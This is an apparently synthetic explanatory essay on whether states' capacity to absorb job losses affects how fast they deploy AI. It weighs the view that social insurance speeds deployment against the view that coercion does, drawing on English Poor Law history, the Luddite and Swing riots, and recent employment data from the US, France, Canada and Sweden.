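# How states' capacity to absorb job losses affects the speed of AI deployment

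## What it means for a state to absorb job losses, and how AI deployment is measured

New technology often lets firms produce the same amount with fewer workers, and those who lose their jobs do not always find others that pay as well. States have responded with unemployment benefits, training, help with moving, laws against dismissal and, at times, military force, but their capacity to respond varies greatly. Economists, historians and political scientists disagree about whether this variation affects how fast a country deploys AI. The question matters for competition between states, above all between the United States and China, because a country that can use AI widely without a revolt by displaced workers might gain more from it than a rival with somewhat better models.

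China's policy shows why the question is hard. The government wants AI in use across the economy by 2030, but it is also telling firms to limit job losses. People who believe an authoritarian state can push through any change it likes will cite the target, while those who believe such a state fears unrest more than an elected government does will cite the instruction to firms.

### Displacement, absorption and the five responses

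Labor displacement occurs when workers lose jobs or tasks because a technology, a closure or a trade shock makes their work unnecessary. A translator who now spends the day correcting machine translations is partly displaced, even though she still earns a salary.

Absorption capacity is a state's ability to let many workers lose their jobs without destitution, unrest or a political block on the change that caused the losses. A state can avoid some of these failures and not others. A government that jails strikers may prevent both unrest and a political block while the strikers' families go hungry, and it is debatable whether such a state has absorbed the losses at all. Nobody measures absorption capacity directly. Researchers instead use proxies such as benefit levels or the strictness of dismissal law, each of which captures only one policy. Some have begun to study a related capacity in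 workers. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* cites Manning and Aguirre (2026), who look at which groups and places would adapt more easily if AI took their jobs.

A state can respond to displacement in five ways, and most states mix them.

- Income support means payments to people who have lost work. A laid-off payroll clerk draws unemployment benefit, or a steelworker of 58 takes early retirement. Economists gauge its generosity by the replacement rate, the share of a worker's former earnings that benefits replace.
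- Retraining prepares people for different work, as when a call-center agent takes a publicly funded course in elder care. Together with job matching, wage subsidies and relocation grants it makes up what economists call active labor market policy.
- Migration takes people to where the jobs are. A family leaves a closed mining town for a growing city.
- Job protection, or employment protection, consists of laws and agreements that make dismissal slow or costly. A bank might have to negotiate with its union and pay a year's wages before it can close a department.
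- Repression is the use of police, troops, criminal law or bans on organizing to stop workers from resisting. The British government sent 12,000 troops against the Luddites, the textile workers who smashed machines between 1811 and 1816. That was a larger force than Wellington took to fight Napoleon in the Peninsular War in 1808, as the economists Frey and Rahbari note in *Automation and its enemies*.

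Unlike the other ways a state can absorb job losses, repression restricts what workers can do about their loss without reducing the loss itself.

### From technology to speed, and the technology trap

Rival accounts of absorption and deployment differ over the same causal chain. A technology makes some work unnecessary, and workers lose jobs or tasks. They resist, or somebody in power fears that they will. A parliament then restricts the technology, a regulator delays an application, or a company quietly drops a project that would have caused a strike. The technology spreads more slowly as a result. A state with high absorption capacity is supposed to interrupt this chain between the job loss and the political reaction.

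Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has warned that AI could destroy half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within a few years and push unemployment to 10 or 20%. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI's Economic Winners*, adapted from a July 2026 book chapter, says it is easy to imagine that if this began to happen, a backlash would slow AI development or deployment for a while, especially in democracies.

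People can also fear job losses before they happen. DG Trésor's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026) describes AI adoption by French firms as still modest, but cites a 2025 survey in which 62% of French people thought that AI puts jobs at risk.

*The Technology Trap* (Frey, 2019) uses its title for a historical situation in which rulers block labor-replacing technology, even though growth depends on it, because they fear that unrest would threaten their power. Many European cities banned automatic looms for this reason in the 17th century. Some economic historians attribute China's late industrialization partly to resistance that lasted even longer there; local workers were still smashing imported sewing machines in the late 19th century. In Frey's account, British governments were the first to side with inventors against rioters, which might explain why Britain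 industrialized first. This explanation is uncertain because it rests on one country, and Britain differed from its neighbors in many other ways.

In Frey's account, the machine-breakers were right that the gains from rising productivity were going to other people. Between 1770 and 1840, British output per worker grew by 46%, while real wages stagnated on average and fell at the bottom of the income distribution. He argues in *The robot revolution is here. Prepare for workers to revolt* (2019) that, unlike the Luddites, who had no political rights, people who fear for their jobs today "can simply show up on Election Day". If he is right, a modern government could fall into the trap even if nobody breaks a machine.

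### An invented example

As a hypothetical example, suppose an AI deployment brings the economy gains of 100 but costs displaced workers 60, for a net gain of 40. Suppose also that workers, or politicians who fear them, block the deployment whenever the uncompensated loss exceeds 30. If L is the workers' loss, r is the replacement rate (the share of the loss that is compensated) and T is the threshold, the deployment is blocked when L × (1 − r) > T.

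With no relief, 60 is more than 30, and the country forgoes a net gain of 40. The other cases change one number at a time.

| Case | Loss left with workers | Threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No relief | 60 | 30 | Blocked |
| Benefits replace 20% of the loss | 48 | 30 | Blocked |
| Benefits replace 60% of the loss | 24 | 30 | Proceeds, with 36 in transfers |
| New jobs halve the loss | 30 | 30 | Proceeds, barely |
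| Coercion doubles the threshold | 60 | 60 | Proceeds, with no relief |

In this example, benefits speed up deployment only once they replace half the loss, and raising them further has no additional effect. A comparison of two countries with replacement rates of 10% and 30% would therefore find that social insurance makes no difference, while a comparison of 40% with 60% would find that it is decisive. Real thresholds vary by industry and by year, which would make the effect more gradual, but the example is a reason to be careful with cross-country averages. It also shows that the gain from deployment can exceed the cost of generous benefits, since 64 of the gain remains for everyone else after 36 in transfers.

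Retraining and migration work as in the new-jobs case, by shrinking the 60. Job protection is harder to classify. If the law obliges the employer to keep half the workers, the workers' total loss falls to 30 and the block disappears. But the wages the firm keeps paying reduce the 100, and a firm that expects no saving may not adopt the technology.

Each of the main views about absorption and deployment treats one of these numbers as the most important. For people who think social insurance speeds deployment, it is the replacement rate, and for people who think coercive states move faster, it is the threshold. Those who stress the cost of dismissal focus on how much of the 100 reaches the firm making the decision. The remaining view is that skills and management matter more, because many firms cannot get the 100 out of the technology, which leaves nothing for anyone to block.

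The 30 is the least reliable number because nobody can observe it in advance. Some people would resist even if they were fully compensated, because a job gives them standing as well as income.

### What adoption figures count

Deployment means using AI in firms, public services and infrastructure. Researchers mostly approximate it with an adoption rate, the share of people, workers or firms that report using AI or are observed using it. This rate depends heavily on whom they count.

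Microsoft estimated that 16.3% of people in the countries it studied used generative AI in the second half of 2025, up from 15.1% in the first half, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. This measures how many people use AI rather than how much they use it, so a student who asks a chatbot for help with an essay counts as much as an accountant who has given it half her work.

Other surveys measure how many workers use AI. *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, by the Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), cites research that puts adoption among American workers near 50%. Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job site Indeed, reports that 29% of Canadian workers say they regularly use AI at work. These figures don't establish that Americans are far ahead, because the Canadian figure covers only regular use.

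Central banks tend to measure AI deployment by counting the firms that use it. Genre and Parpais (2026), economists at the Banque de France, surveyed some 7,000 French firms between late February and early April 2026. They found that two-thirds of firms with 20 or more employees used generative AI, from 64% of the smallest to more than 80% of those with 500 or more. The survey includes experimental, limited and intensive use, so a firm where only one department is experimenting counts as an adopter. Only 31% of adopters said they had already seen productivity gains, or about a fifth of all the firms.

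Measured AI adoption can depend more on how much use counts as adoption than on the country. In late 2025 the European Central Bank asked more than 5,000 firms about their use of AI. About 33% used it infrequently, 31% moderately and 7% significantly, while 27% did not use it yet. The survey's adoption rate is therefore 71% if any use counts, 38% if use must be at least moderate, and 7% if it must be significant.

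None of these measures counts the jobs that AI has replaced, so adoption can be high where AI has displaced almost nobody and modest where it has displaced many workers. If every doctor in a hospital dictates letters to an AI system, all of them count as users, though the hospital may have dismissed nobody. If an insurer closes its claims department and runs the work through one AI system, a survey of firms records one more adopter, and surveys of workers leave out any former claims staff who are out of work.

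The Council on Foreign Relations calls deployment "fairly independent" of frontier development, the building of the most capable AI models. A state can develop AI quickly but deploy it slowly. The United States leads in frontier models, and its private investment in AI in 2024 was nearly twelve times China's, yet it ranked only twenty-fourth in Microsoft's count of users. Development also depends less on absorption capacity, since training a model puts few people out of work. Fear of job losses can still affect it, however, and some American state governments have pushed back against new data centers partly because of worries about employment.

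### Jobs lost to AI so far

AI has so far only lightly tested states' capacity to absorb job losses. The most detailed evidence comes from the United States, where Brynjolfsson and colleagues used records from the payroll company ADP to follow between 3.5 and 5 million workers a month at the same set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by AI exposure, a rating of how far language models could take over the tasks in a job. The rating doesn't measure how much employers actually use AI, which may be far less.

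Total employment in the sample rose by about 6% between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026. In the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI, it rose by about 4%, which is at most a mild slowdown. But among people aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10% in the other three. Their employment in the two most exposed fifths was therefore 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the other three. That shortfall was 15% a year earlier. Experienced workers had no comparable shortfall.

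Two further details make AI a plausible cause. The declines are concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks in place of workers, and they do not appear where AI mostly assists workers. The gap also kept widening long after interest rates had peaked. However, the gap shrinks when the economists control for education, some of the divergence began before generative AI, and the gap is larger in the ADP records than in national surveys. The economists call their results descriptive and do not claim to have estimated a causal effect.

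France looks similar. *Generative AI*, a study by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues that the Banque de France published in October 2026, found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations. Among people aged 21 to 29, it had fallen 28.3% since November 2022 in the most exposed occupations and 7.5% in the least exposed, according to Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés* (2026), and the gap narrows with age. But contract terminations also fell, and firms that use AI intensively employ about as many people as other firms.

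In Canada, by contrast, Statistics Canada's *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (2026) found that employment generally grew between November 2022 and December 2025 whatever an occupation's exposure to AI. A later study by the agency found little evidence that AI explains the decline in youth hiring, according to MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*. Signal49's *AI on the Horizon* found that Canadian businesses have hired less since chatbots arrived, but in exposed and unexposed work alike, and that almost 90% of the firms that adopted AI report no change in employment. Signal49 also mentions trade disputes and weak consumer sentiment.

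A general slump of that kind cannot by itself explain the American and French results, because they compare exposed with less exposed jobs in the same economy. But the American gap is smaller in national surveys, so part of the disagreement with Canada may come from the ADP sample. Total employment shows no broad loss of jobs to AI in any of the three countries.

Sweden is somewhere in between. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in highly exposed occupations fell by about 1.6% for women and 0.7% for men, according to figures published by ProMarket. These declines are much smaller than the American 11%, but the two studies define exposed work differently, so the comparison cannot show that Swedish institutions are the reason.

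Job losses may grow. Genre and Parpais found that French firms expect AI to reduce employment moderately over the next three years. Across the euro area, however, the manufacturing and service firms that use AI most still tend to expect faster growth in their own staff, according to the Banque de France (2026).

For now, employers in the United States and France are adjusting to AI mainly by hiring less, and many protections against job loss do little for people who were never hired. A 23-year-old who can't find a first job has no former earnings for a benefit to replace, no contract for dismissal law to protect, and probably no union that could strike on her behalf. Retraining or moving to another city might still help her. An employer who shrinks a department by not replacing people who leave can save on wages without giving any particular worker a reason to resist.

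## The view that social insurance speeds deployment

Carl Benedikt Frey, the Oxford economist who wrote *The Technology Trap*, argued in an August 2026 article in The Korea Times that welfare spending speeds the adoption of new technology. When a state can credibly promise that losing a job to a machine will not mean destitution, he writes, workers and their representatives are more likely to accept the machine. He expects the country that makes its workers "secure enough to let the machines in" to win the AI race. His view contradicts welfare spending's reputation for slowing new technology, which comes from the taxes that productive firms and workers pay to support people who are out of work.

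The idea that social insurance helps new technology spread is more than two centuries old. *What Did the Old Poor Law Really Accomplish?* (Greif and Iyigun, 2013) quotes Sir Frederick Morton Eden, who investigated English poverty in the 1790s. Eden accepted that labor-saving machines put industrious people out of work, but he thought they made the country richer. He wanted poor relief to soften the harm without delaying the machines' adoption. As he saw it, the alternative was the Turkish policy of keeping out the printing press to protect people who copied books by hand.

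### Four premises

Frey does not lay his argument out formally, but it needs something like these premises:

1. Workers who expect to lose from a technology can slow it down, either directly or because the government fears them.
2. Workers resist less when they expect compensation.
3. Workers believe that the state will pay the compensation and keep paying it.
4. The taxes that fund the compensation slow deployment by less than the resistance would have.

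If all four hold, a country with better social insurance deploys AI faster than an otherwise similar country. If workers have no power to slow a technology, insurance may still be humane, but it will not speed deployment.

The premise about taxes is probably the easiest to defend. Bruenig (2026) argues in *Labor-saving technologies 🤝 the welfare state* that productive technology makes welfare programs easier to provide, because there is more to share. The state still has to tax whoever gained, which is harder if the profits go to an AI company in another country.

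A more serious difficulty is that workers have reason to doubt the promise. They have to stop resisting now, while the state pays over many years. Once an insurer has closed its claims department, the former staff can no longer strike, and the government that made the promise may lose an election or run short of money. Economists call this a commitment problem, because a government cannot easily bind itself to do something it will later have reason to avoid.

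In the invented example, workers stand to lose 60 and block the deployment if they expect to lose more than 30 after compensation. Suppose the state promises to replace 60% of the loss, and workers think it will keep its promise with probability p. They then expect to lose 60 × (1 − 0.6p), which is 30 or less only if p is at least 83%. Workers who think the state is 70% likely to pay expect to lose about 35, so they block a deployment they would have accepted if they trusted the state.

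Benefits also run out. Suppose losing a job lowers a worker's income by the same amount each year for ten years, and the state replaces 60% of the loss for the first two. The state then covers 12% of the total, and workers bear the other 88% even if everyone trusts the state to pay. So two countries with the same replacement rate can offer very different security if their benefits last for different lengths of time.

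A legal right to benefits, a tax reserved for them and a long record of payment should make a promise of support more believable, and it presumably helps if the recipients can vote. Economic growth can partly substitute for these safeguards. Frey acknowledges that South Korea and Taiwan industrialized while suppressing independent unions, and he thinks workers put up with it partly because factory jobs and living standards were visibly improving. He doubts that a slower-growing China can offer the same to the educated young people whose work AI threatens.

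### Relief under the Old Poor Law

Frey's main historical evidence is England's Old Poor Law, which lasted from 1601 to 1834. Each of about 15,000 parishes and townships had to support its own poor and levied a property tax, the poor rate, to do so. The ratepayers who ran the parish appointed overseers, who collected the tax and decided who qualified for help. A justice of the peace could order an overseer to pay if he had refused someone unjustly. Frey writes that most parishes gave cash to people who were out of work or earned very little, and that they also covered rents, supplied bread and fuel, and paid for medical care.

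The sums were large for a poor country. Greif and Iyigun put relief at 0.7% of GDP in 1750 and 1.7% in 1803, when about 11% of the population received it and it equaled 31.8% of the income of the poorest 30% of households. That last figure may be high, since their companion paper, *Social Institutions, Violence, and Innovations* (2012), estimates that relief at its peak may have raised the incomes of the bottom 40% by 14 to 25%. Either way, England spent 7.5 times as much per head on relief as France did in the 1780s, and 2.5 times as much as the Netherlands did in the 1820s.

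The English system also came close to solving the commitment problem. The English poor had a legal right to relief, and a special tax funded it. On the continent, relief depended on donations, subsidies and general revenue, and local authorities usually had discretion over who got it. But an act of 1662 let English parishes send newcomers, including people who had moved in search of work, back to the parish where they had a right of residence. Many parishes helped outsiders anyway, and in 1803 more than 16% of the people on relief were not parishioners.

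### Relief and riots in 39 counties

Greif and Iyigun tested whether relief reduced unrest by comparing England's 39 counties. They observed relief at six dates (1685, 1750, 1776, 1784, 1803 and 1815) and counted the food riots in each county between one date and the next, with the last period running to 1830. In their baseline estimate, counties with one standard deviation more relief per head had about half as many food riots in the period that followed. Relief seems to have affected whether a county had any riots rather than how many, since among counties with at least one riot, those with more relief did not have fewer.

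Frey relies on this study, but its results are less solid than his summary suggests. Relief and riots both rose over the period, and when the economists allow for changes common to all counties, the calming effect is no longer statistically significant. It becomes significant again if they leave out the relief data for 1815, but only at the 10% level, and the margins of error for that estimate are based on only three groups of counties (north, middle and south), too few for the usual formulas to be reliable. When they compare each county with itself over time, two of their three statistical models show a strong effect and the third shows none. They do find a calming effect in all six estimates that use a different historian's shorter list of riots.

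For four of the six dates, Greif and Iyigun measure relief by the total tax a county raised for local purposes, only part of which went to the poor. Counties that raised more also spent much more on law enforcement, so they may have been calmer because they had more constables. Greif and Iyigun include law enforcement in some estimates, and the effect of relief remains, but they entered zero for the many counties whose law enforcement figures were missing.

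Relief may have followed unrest as well as preventing it, since parishes tended to raise it after bad harvests and riots. Greif and Iyigun argue that this would hide the calming effect, because the most troubled places would also have the most generous relief. That is right when relief and riots are measured in the same year, but they measure relief first and riots later. They also find that counties with many riots in one period tended to have fewer in the next, so a county that rioted, raised its relief and then quieted down by itself would look like a success for the Poor Law. Most of their estimates control for earlier riots, which should remove some of this problem, but hardly all of it when one of the periods is 64 years long.

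Their other remedy is to use instruments, factors that affect a county's riots only by changing how much relief it gives. They chose the amount of usable land and the share of people killed by the Black Death in the 14th century. By their own tests, neither predicts relief very strongly. Both are also correlated with riots in estimates that already account for relief, which suggests that they affect riots in some other way. Usable land, for example, obviously affects the food supply.

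### Food riots and machine-breaking

Even a perfect estimate of how much relief reduced food riots would not show that relief reduces resistance to new technology. In a typical food riot, a crowd seized grain or forced a dealer to lower his price. Greif and Iyigun count 101 significant riots and protests between 1770 and 1806, of which 21 were about food and 13 were about new technology. Relief should work particularly well against food riots because it helps people get food. A weaver whose trade is disappearing might still want to destroy the loom even if he has enough to eat.

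Greif and Iyigun do not test machine-breaking separately. The closest category in their data is protest over land and enclosure, in which villagers fought the loss of common land they had used to support themselves. Counties with more relief had more of these protests. Greif and Iyigun contrast this result with the one for food riots, reasoning that relief should do little about protests with weaker economic motives, but earlier in the same paper they list enclosures among the economic causes of disorder. Losing common land is much more like losing a job to a machine than paying too much for bread is, so this result counts against Frey's use of the evidence.

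Timing is also a problem for Frey's claim that counties with more relief had fewer riots as the economy industrialized. Greif and Iyigun date the calming effect to the late 17th century and most of the 18th, and conclude that it had faded by the early 19th, when mechanization was spreading fast. Between 1816 and 1830, the counties with more relief had more food riots. Their explanation follows the economist Thomas Malthus, who attacked the Poor Law for encouraging the poor to have children. They argue that by about 1800 relief was increasing the population and so lowering wages, which created some of the poverty it was supposed to relieve.

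The best-known attacks on machines also took place while the Old Poor Law was in force. The Luddites were active between 1803 and 1817, when national spending on relief rose from £4.1 million to £7.9 million. In the Swing riots of 1830, farm workers destroyed threshing machines, and *Rage against the Machines* (Caprettini and Voth, 2020) found that parishes with the machines were about twice as likely to riot. Some rioters were angry about relief itself. *The Interaction of Structural Factors and Diffusion in Social Unrest* (Aidt and Leon-Ablan, 2021) reports that they assaulted poor law officials and wanted an end to the mixing of relief with wages.

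A supporter of Frey's view could reply that the promise of relief was losing credibility by 1830. Spending per head had fallen from 12 shillings and 10 pence in 1815–1820 to 9 shillings and 9 pence, according to the history website The Peel Web, and parishes were trying to deter people from applying. This is a reasonable explanation for the Swing riots, although prices also fell, so the real cut was smaller. It does not explain the Luddites, who broke machines while spending was rising. Both episodes might also have been worse without relief.

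### More patents, and relief in China

In the companion paper, Greif and Iyigun ask whether relief also encouraged innovation, and they describe two ways it could have. People who know they will not starve can take the risk of inventing something, and inventors have more to gain where displaced workers are less likely to wreck the invention. John Kay's case illustrates the second. In July 1733 he formed a partnership in Colchester to make his flying shuttle, which sped up weaving. By September the local weavers had petitioned the king to stop it, and Kay later moved to France. The Poor Law was then more than 130 years old, so relief was evidently not enough to make Colchester's weavers accept new machines.

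Counties with more relief per head had more patents, and the link is statistically significant in three of six estimates. But riots have no significant effect on patents in any of the six, although the paper's abstract states that riots reduced innovation. So the evidence supports the idea that insurance helps inventors take risks, while Frey's argument depends on the idea that it calms the people whom inventions threaten.

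The 581 patents date from 1797 to 1820, so most come from years when the calming effect had already weakened. Each patent also counts toward the county where its inventor lived, though the machine might have been used elsewhere. For AI, the nearest equivalent of patenting would be frontier development rather than deployment.

*Social Organizations, Violence & Modern Growth* (Greif and Iyigun, 2013), a short summary of the research program, adds a comparison of 17 European states. States with more effective poor relief showed more exhibits and won more awards at the international exhibitions of 1851 and 1876. Greif and Iyigun call this evidence highly suggestive. It is hard to interpret, because richer states can afford both better relief and better inventors, and England had abolished the Old Poor Law before either exhibition opened.

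The comparison with China suggests that who controls social insurance matters, as well as how much is spent on it. In China the clan looked after its poor, often from a trust set up for the purpose. *Risk, Institutions and Growth* (Greif, Iyigun and Sasson, 2011) argues that this system originally protected people better than the Church and the guilds did in England. But the clan's elders, who paid when younger members failed, also had a strong say in what those members could try, and older people tend to be more cautious. English ratepayers also paid for other people's failures, but the law gave them no control over the risks those people took.

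The three economists built and simulated a model of the two systems. With equally good insurance in both countries, China fails to move to modern growth if its elders start out just 11% more averse to risk than the young. China would then have needed roughly twice as much insurance as England to make the transition. The simulation can show that the mechanism is strong enough to matter, but not that it actually operated. The economists also assume that England and China differed only in their systems of relief, though they acknowledge that the countries differed in many other ways, including politics and natural resources.

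If they are right, the amount of insurance matters less than whether its providers can veto change. Frey makes a related complaint about modern Europe, where he thinks rules that protect particular jobs delay AI, while benefits that protect workers would not. But he explains China's late industrialization differently, blaming craft guilds that resisted mechanization to protect their members.

### What happened when England cut relief

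In 1834 Parliament replaced the Old Poor Law with a much harsher system, which tried to confine relief to workhouses where conditions were deliberately worse than those of the poorest independent laborer. The legal right to relief had lasted 233 years, but it depended on a legislature that the poor could not vote for. This is another example of the commitment problem, though over a longer period than any worker would have considered.

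The cut is a cleaner test than the earlier comparisons because the central government imposed it at a known date and it hit some counties much harder than others. Melander and Miotto (2023), in *Welfare Cuts and Crime*, followed 52 English and Welsh counties from 1820 to 1842 and compared those that had spent a lot on relief with those that had spent little. They estimate that the cut caused about 2,700 more non-violent property crimes a year, an increase of 17.2%. The effect was stronger in winter, when farm work was scarce.

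This supports part of Frey's case, since it shows that taking income away from insecure people made more of them break the law. It also covers a period in which Greif and Iyigun found no calming effect on riots. But the crimes were mostly ones like larceny and poaching, which do nothing to delay the adoption of power looms.

*What Did the Old Poor Law Really Accomplish?*, the study of relief and riots, is still a discussion paper, and nobody seems to have repeated it directly. An economics database lists a handful of works that cite it, but none includes a new test.

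Britain kept mechanizing as the share of the population on relief fell from 11.4% in 1803 to 2.4% in 1901. Greif and Iyigun argue that insurance mattered most early on, when labor markets were too thin for displaced people to find new work, and that growth later reduced the need for it. They also note that the authorities used force more often as relief shrank. Scotland, which never adopted the Old Poor Law and put down riots by the poor with force, also industrialized early. The English record is compatible with insurance having helped, but job growth and force could apparently serve some of the same purpose.

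### What the argument predicts for AI

If Frey is right, social insurance should speed adoption mainly where AI replaces workers. A country with good benefits should be quicker to replace insurance claims handlers with AI, but it should have no particular advantage in giving doctors dictation software. A comparison of overall adoption rates could therefore miss the effect.

The argument also implies that freelance translators and graduates without a first job, who mostly do not receive unemployment benefits, should oppose AI more strongly than insured employees in similar work. Frey adds that a shrinking share of unemployed people in the United States receive unemployment insurance. On his account, as job losses grow, opposition to AI should be stronger there than in Denmark, where employers can easily dismiss workers and benefits are generous.

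Several findings would count against his argument. A government might extend benefits to a new group of workers and see no change in how many of them want to restrict AI. Countries with generous benefits might restrict job-replacing AI as often as countries with meager ones. Or countries with meager benefits might deploy it just as fast without repression, in which case insurance would not be necessary for fast deployment. If opposition fell but firms still held back from deploying AI, his argument about workers could be correct but explain little about the speed of deployment.

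Researchers could test the commitment problem now, before many people lose their jobs. They could ask workers in exposed occupations what they would expect to receive if AI replaced them, and for how long, and compare the answers with what the law provides. Much lower expectations would suggest that raising benefits is less urgent than convincing workers they will receive the existing ones. The claim that social insurance speeds deployment will take longer to test, because insurance can't reduce resistance to job losses that few workers yet expect to suffer themselves.

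## The view that coercive states deploy faster

A government can stop displaced workers from resisting instead of compensating them. Elected governments have to bargain with unions, defend their decisions in court and face voters who have lost their jobs, which takes time. A government that can ban unions, instruct judges and break up protests could impose the same job losses without negotiating. In the invented example, this is the case where coercion doubles the threshold.

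Kai-Fu Lee, a venture capitalist who once ran Google's business in China, takes this view of AI. He told the consulting firm McKinsey that when AI threatens American jobs, the truckers' union will ask the president to slow it down, whereas "in China, it's full speed ahead with AI". He calls the Chinese government techno-utilitarian, meaning that it releases a new technology first and deals with the problems later. His book *AI Superpowers* (2018) applies the argument to self-driving cars. According to Cha's *Techno Dystopia*, a review of the book in a Hong Kong literary journal, Lee expects them to become common in China fairly soon. In his account, Chinese officials answer only to their superiors, so the loss of many drivers' jobs would not stop a technology the government considers worthwhile.

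Frey summarizes this view in The Korea Times, though he rejects it. On this view, an authoritarian state can be a "deployment machine", while liberal democracies are "deliberation machines".

American ports are better evidence about one union and the politicians who court it than about deliberation in elected governments generally. The International Longshoremen's Association, which represents dockworkers on the East and Gulf coasts, opposes automated terminals, and Donald Trump promised the union his support. In *Yes America Should Automate Dock Work* (2024), the Washington think tank ITIF complains that other nations do not put up with such demands. The two best American ports in the ranking it cites came 53rd and 55th. China has far more modern ports, but ITIF adds that most other advanced economies do too, and many of those are democracies with strong dockworkers' unions.

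### Authoritarian advantages that do not involve workers

Most writers who see an authoritarian advantage in AI attribute it to something other than power over workers. In The Strategist's *Authoritarian countries’ AI advantage*, the legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang argues that domestic surveillance creates demand for facial recognition, and that government contracts give the firms that supply it large amounts of data. She adds that China and the United Arab Emirates enforce privacy and copyright law loosely when it gets in the way of AI. Dizikes's *How an “AI-tocracy” emerges* (2023) reports a similar finding by the MIT economist Martin Beraja and his co-authors, that China's spending on facial recognition helps the government repress dissent and may also improve the technology. In these accounts, repression speeds up AI because the police buy the technology, but a government that spends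 heavily on surveillance could still hesitate to let banks replace their clerks.

Chatham House (2024), which covers AI in Chinese workplaces, deals more directly with labor, but it attributes the fast launch of AI products in China to competition and light regulation. In its view, the lack of independent unions and the loose labor laws instead allow employers to collect more data about their workers and profile them more aggressively. This should help companies that sell monitoring software, whether or not the monitored workers lose their jobs.

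Other versions of the argument are broader. Chatham House's *China's 'smart authoritarianism' has upended ideas about autocracies' limitations* (2025) notes that China has made AI a national priority and is building it into industrial automation, logistics and finance. Gardels (2026), in *Why China Will Rule AI*, argues that open societies are at a disadvantage because nobody in them has the authority to control dangerous frontier models. A government with that authority could slow AI as easily as speed it up. The Peace Research Institute Oslo's *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence* denies that AI inherently favors autocracies or democracies, and says its effects depend on factors such as the capacity of existing institutions and the strength of civil society.

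Dan Wang, who calls China an "engineering state" and the United States a "lawyerly society", has partly revised his earlier view that China was better placed to win in the long run. One of his reasons for that view was that China makes better coordinated efforts to use AI throughout its economy. In Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, published by the Hoover Institution in November 2026, he gives more weight to China's shortage of computing power, its weak economy and its entrepreneurs' fear of the state. The heads of Chinese AI labs know that the state can do to them what it did to Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, when it cracked down on technology companies in 2020.

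Wang's last point, which Lee leaves out, is that a state strong enough to ignore displaced truck drivers can also ruin the company that displaced them. Firms therefore face a commitment problem too, since they have to invest now and trust the government not to change its policy.

Wang also cites a Stanford survey in which 84% of Chinese people said they were optimistic about AI, more than double the American share. A government does not need to force a technology on people who welcome it, and an outsider could easily mistake their consent for coercion. But people may be optimistic because they still have their jobs.

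### Britain, from the Luddites to Captain Swing

Britain made machine-breaking a capital crime. Frey dates this to 1812, when the government sent the army against the Luddites, while a review of his book by FEPS (2020), a Brussels think tank, dates it to 1769. They probably mean different laws, since the earlier one protected mills and the later one covered the stocking frames that Luddites were smashing around Nottingham. According to the review, the courts routinely hanged Luddites.

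Machines spread in Britain after the state used force against the Luddites. In the 1790s most cotton firms employed at most ten skilled workers, and by the early 1830s the average Manchester mill employed about 400 mostly unskilled ones. But it is hard to tell how much force contributed, because there is no comparable part of Britain where the state left the Luddites alone, and national spending on poor relief was rising at the same time. There is also no reliable count of the people who had lost work to machines by 1812. FEPS mentions two other causes of the spread from Frey's book, a commercial class with influence in Parliament and the fear that Britain would be weaker against foreign rivals without new technology.

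The evidence on the Swing riots is much better. Threshing, which separates grain from chaff, provided up to half of a farm laborer's winter income. Caprettini and Voth explain that a horse-powered machine let each worker thresh about five times as much, and a water-powered one ten times. Winter unemployment was 7.6% where the machines had spread and 5.5% elsewhere. The first riots broke out in Kent in August 1830, and more than 3,000 incidents followed across 45 counties. Rioters attacked 514 threshing machines in the second half of that year. The government eventually sent in army units, and a special commission passed 252 death sentences, most of which the authorities did not carry out.

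Caprettini and Voth located the machines through advertisements in 60 regional newspapers and through official farm surveys. Among the 9,674 parishes they compared, the probability of a riot was 13.6% in those without a recorded machine and 26.1% in those with one.

A comparison like this could understate the machines' effect, because farmers who expected trouble may not have bought one. Caprettini and Voth therefore used differences in soil to estimate the effect. Early threshing machines were profitable only for wheat, and English farmers grew less wheat on heavy clay, so parishes with more clay had fewer machines for reasons unrelated to the laborers' mood. Those parishes had been no calmer before 1830. By this method, each additional machine led to more than six additional riots, compared with about 0.4 in the simple comparison.

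The larger figure is probably too high for a single machine, because the newspapers missed most machines. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, but only 36 of those parishes had an advertisement that mentioned one. If there were about nine machines for every one recorded, the effect is closer to 0.7 riots per machine, which is still large compared with the average of 0.3 riots per parish.

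The most important question for the coercion view is whether threshing machines then spread more slowly where there had been riots. These data cannot be used to answer it because they end in July 1830. In *Captain Swing* (1969), the historians Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé concluded that threshing machines did not return on the old scale, and that the farm laborers had been the most successful machine-breakers of the century. If they are right, the state put down the riots but failed to protect the technology. Soldiers could disperse a crowd, but they could not guard every barn against arson for years afterwards, and farmers who had given up their machines still had to live among their laborers.

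Their conclusion is difficult to test. The riots were most common where machines were most common, so adoption might have slowed in those places because the farmers who wanted a machine already had one. Low wages would also have made machines less attractive, with or without a riot. A good test would follow parishes with similar soil, some with riots and some without, into the 1840s.

The timing of the force also mattered. In *The Social Dynamics of Collective Action*, Aidt, Leon and Satchell (2017) followed the riots week by week and found that they spread mainly from neighbor to neighbor. When the parishes around a village averaged one more riot, the village's own riots nearly tripled the following week. Over the whole uprising, this contagion multiplied the effect of local conditions by 2.65. This implies that troops who stopped an early riot would also have prevented some later ones,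 but the government left the riots more or less unchecked for some time.

The government also had to make concessions despite the repression. The riots made many people fear that England was close to revolution, which helped the Great Reform Act of 1832 pass. The act extended the vote, but not to farm laborers, so most of the people who had lost their winter work did not gain it.

Factory jobs seem to have reduced unrest in the countryside too. In the half of parishes nearest to a manufacturing center, the link between machines and riots was only a third as strong as in the other half. Caprettini and Voth suggest that laborers there could leave for a factory instead of rioting, although they consider this result tentative. As with the Luddites, any estimate of how much the army helped machines spread has to account for the effect of jobs in manufacturing centers such as Manchester.

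### English towns where workers could organize

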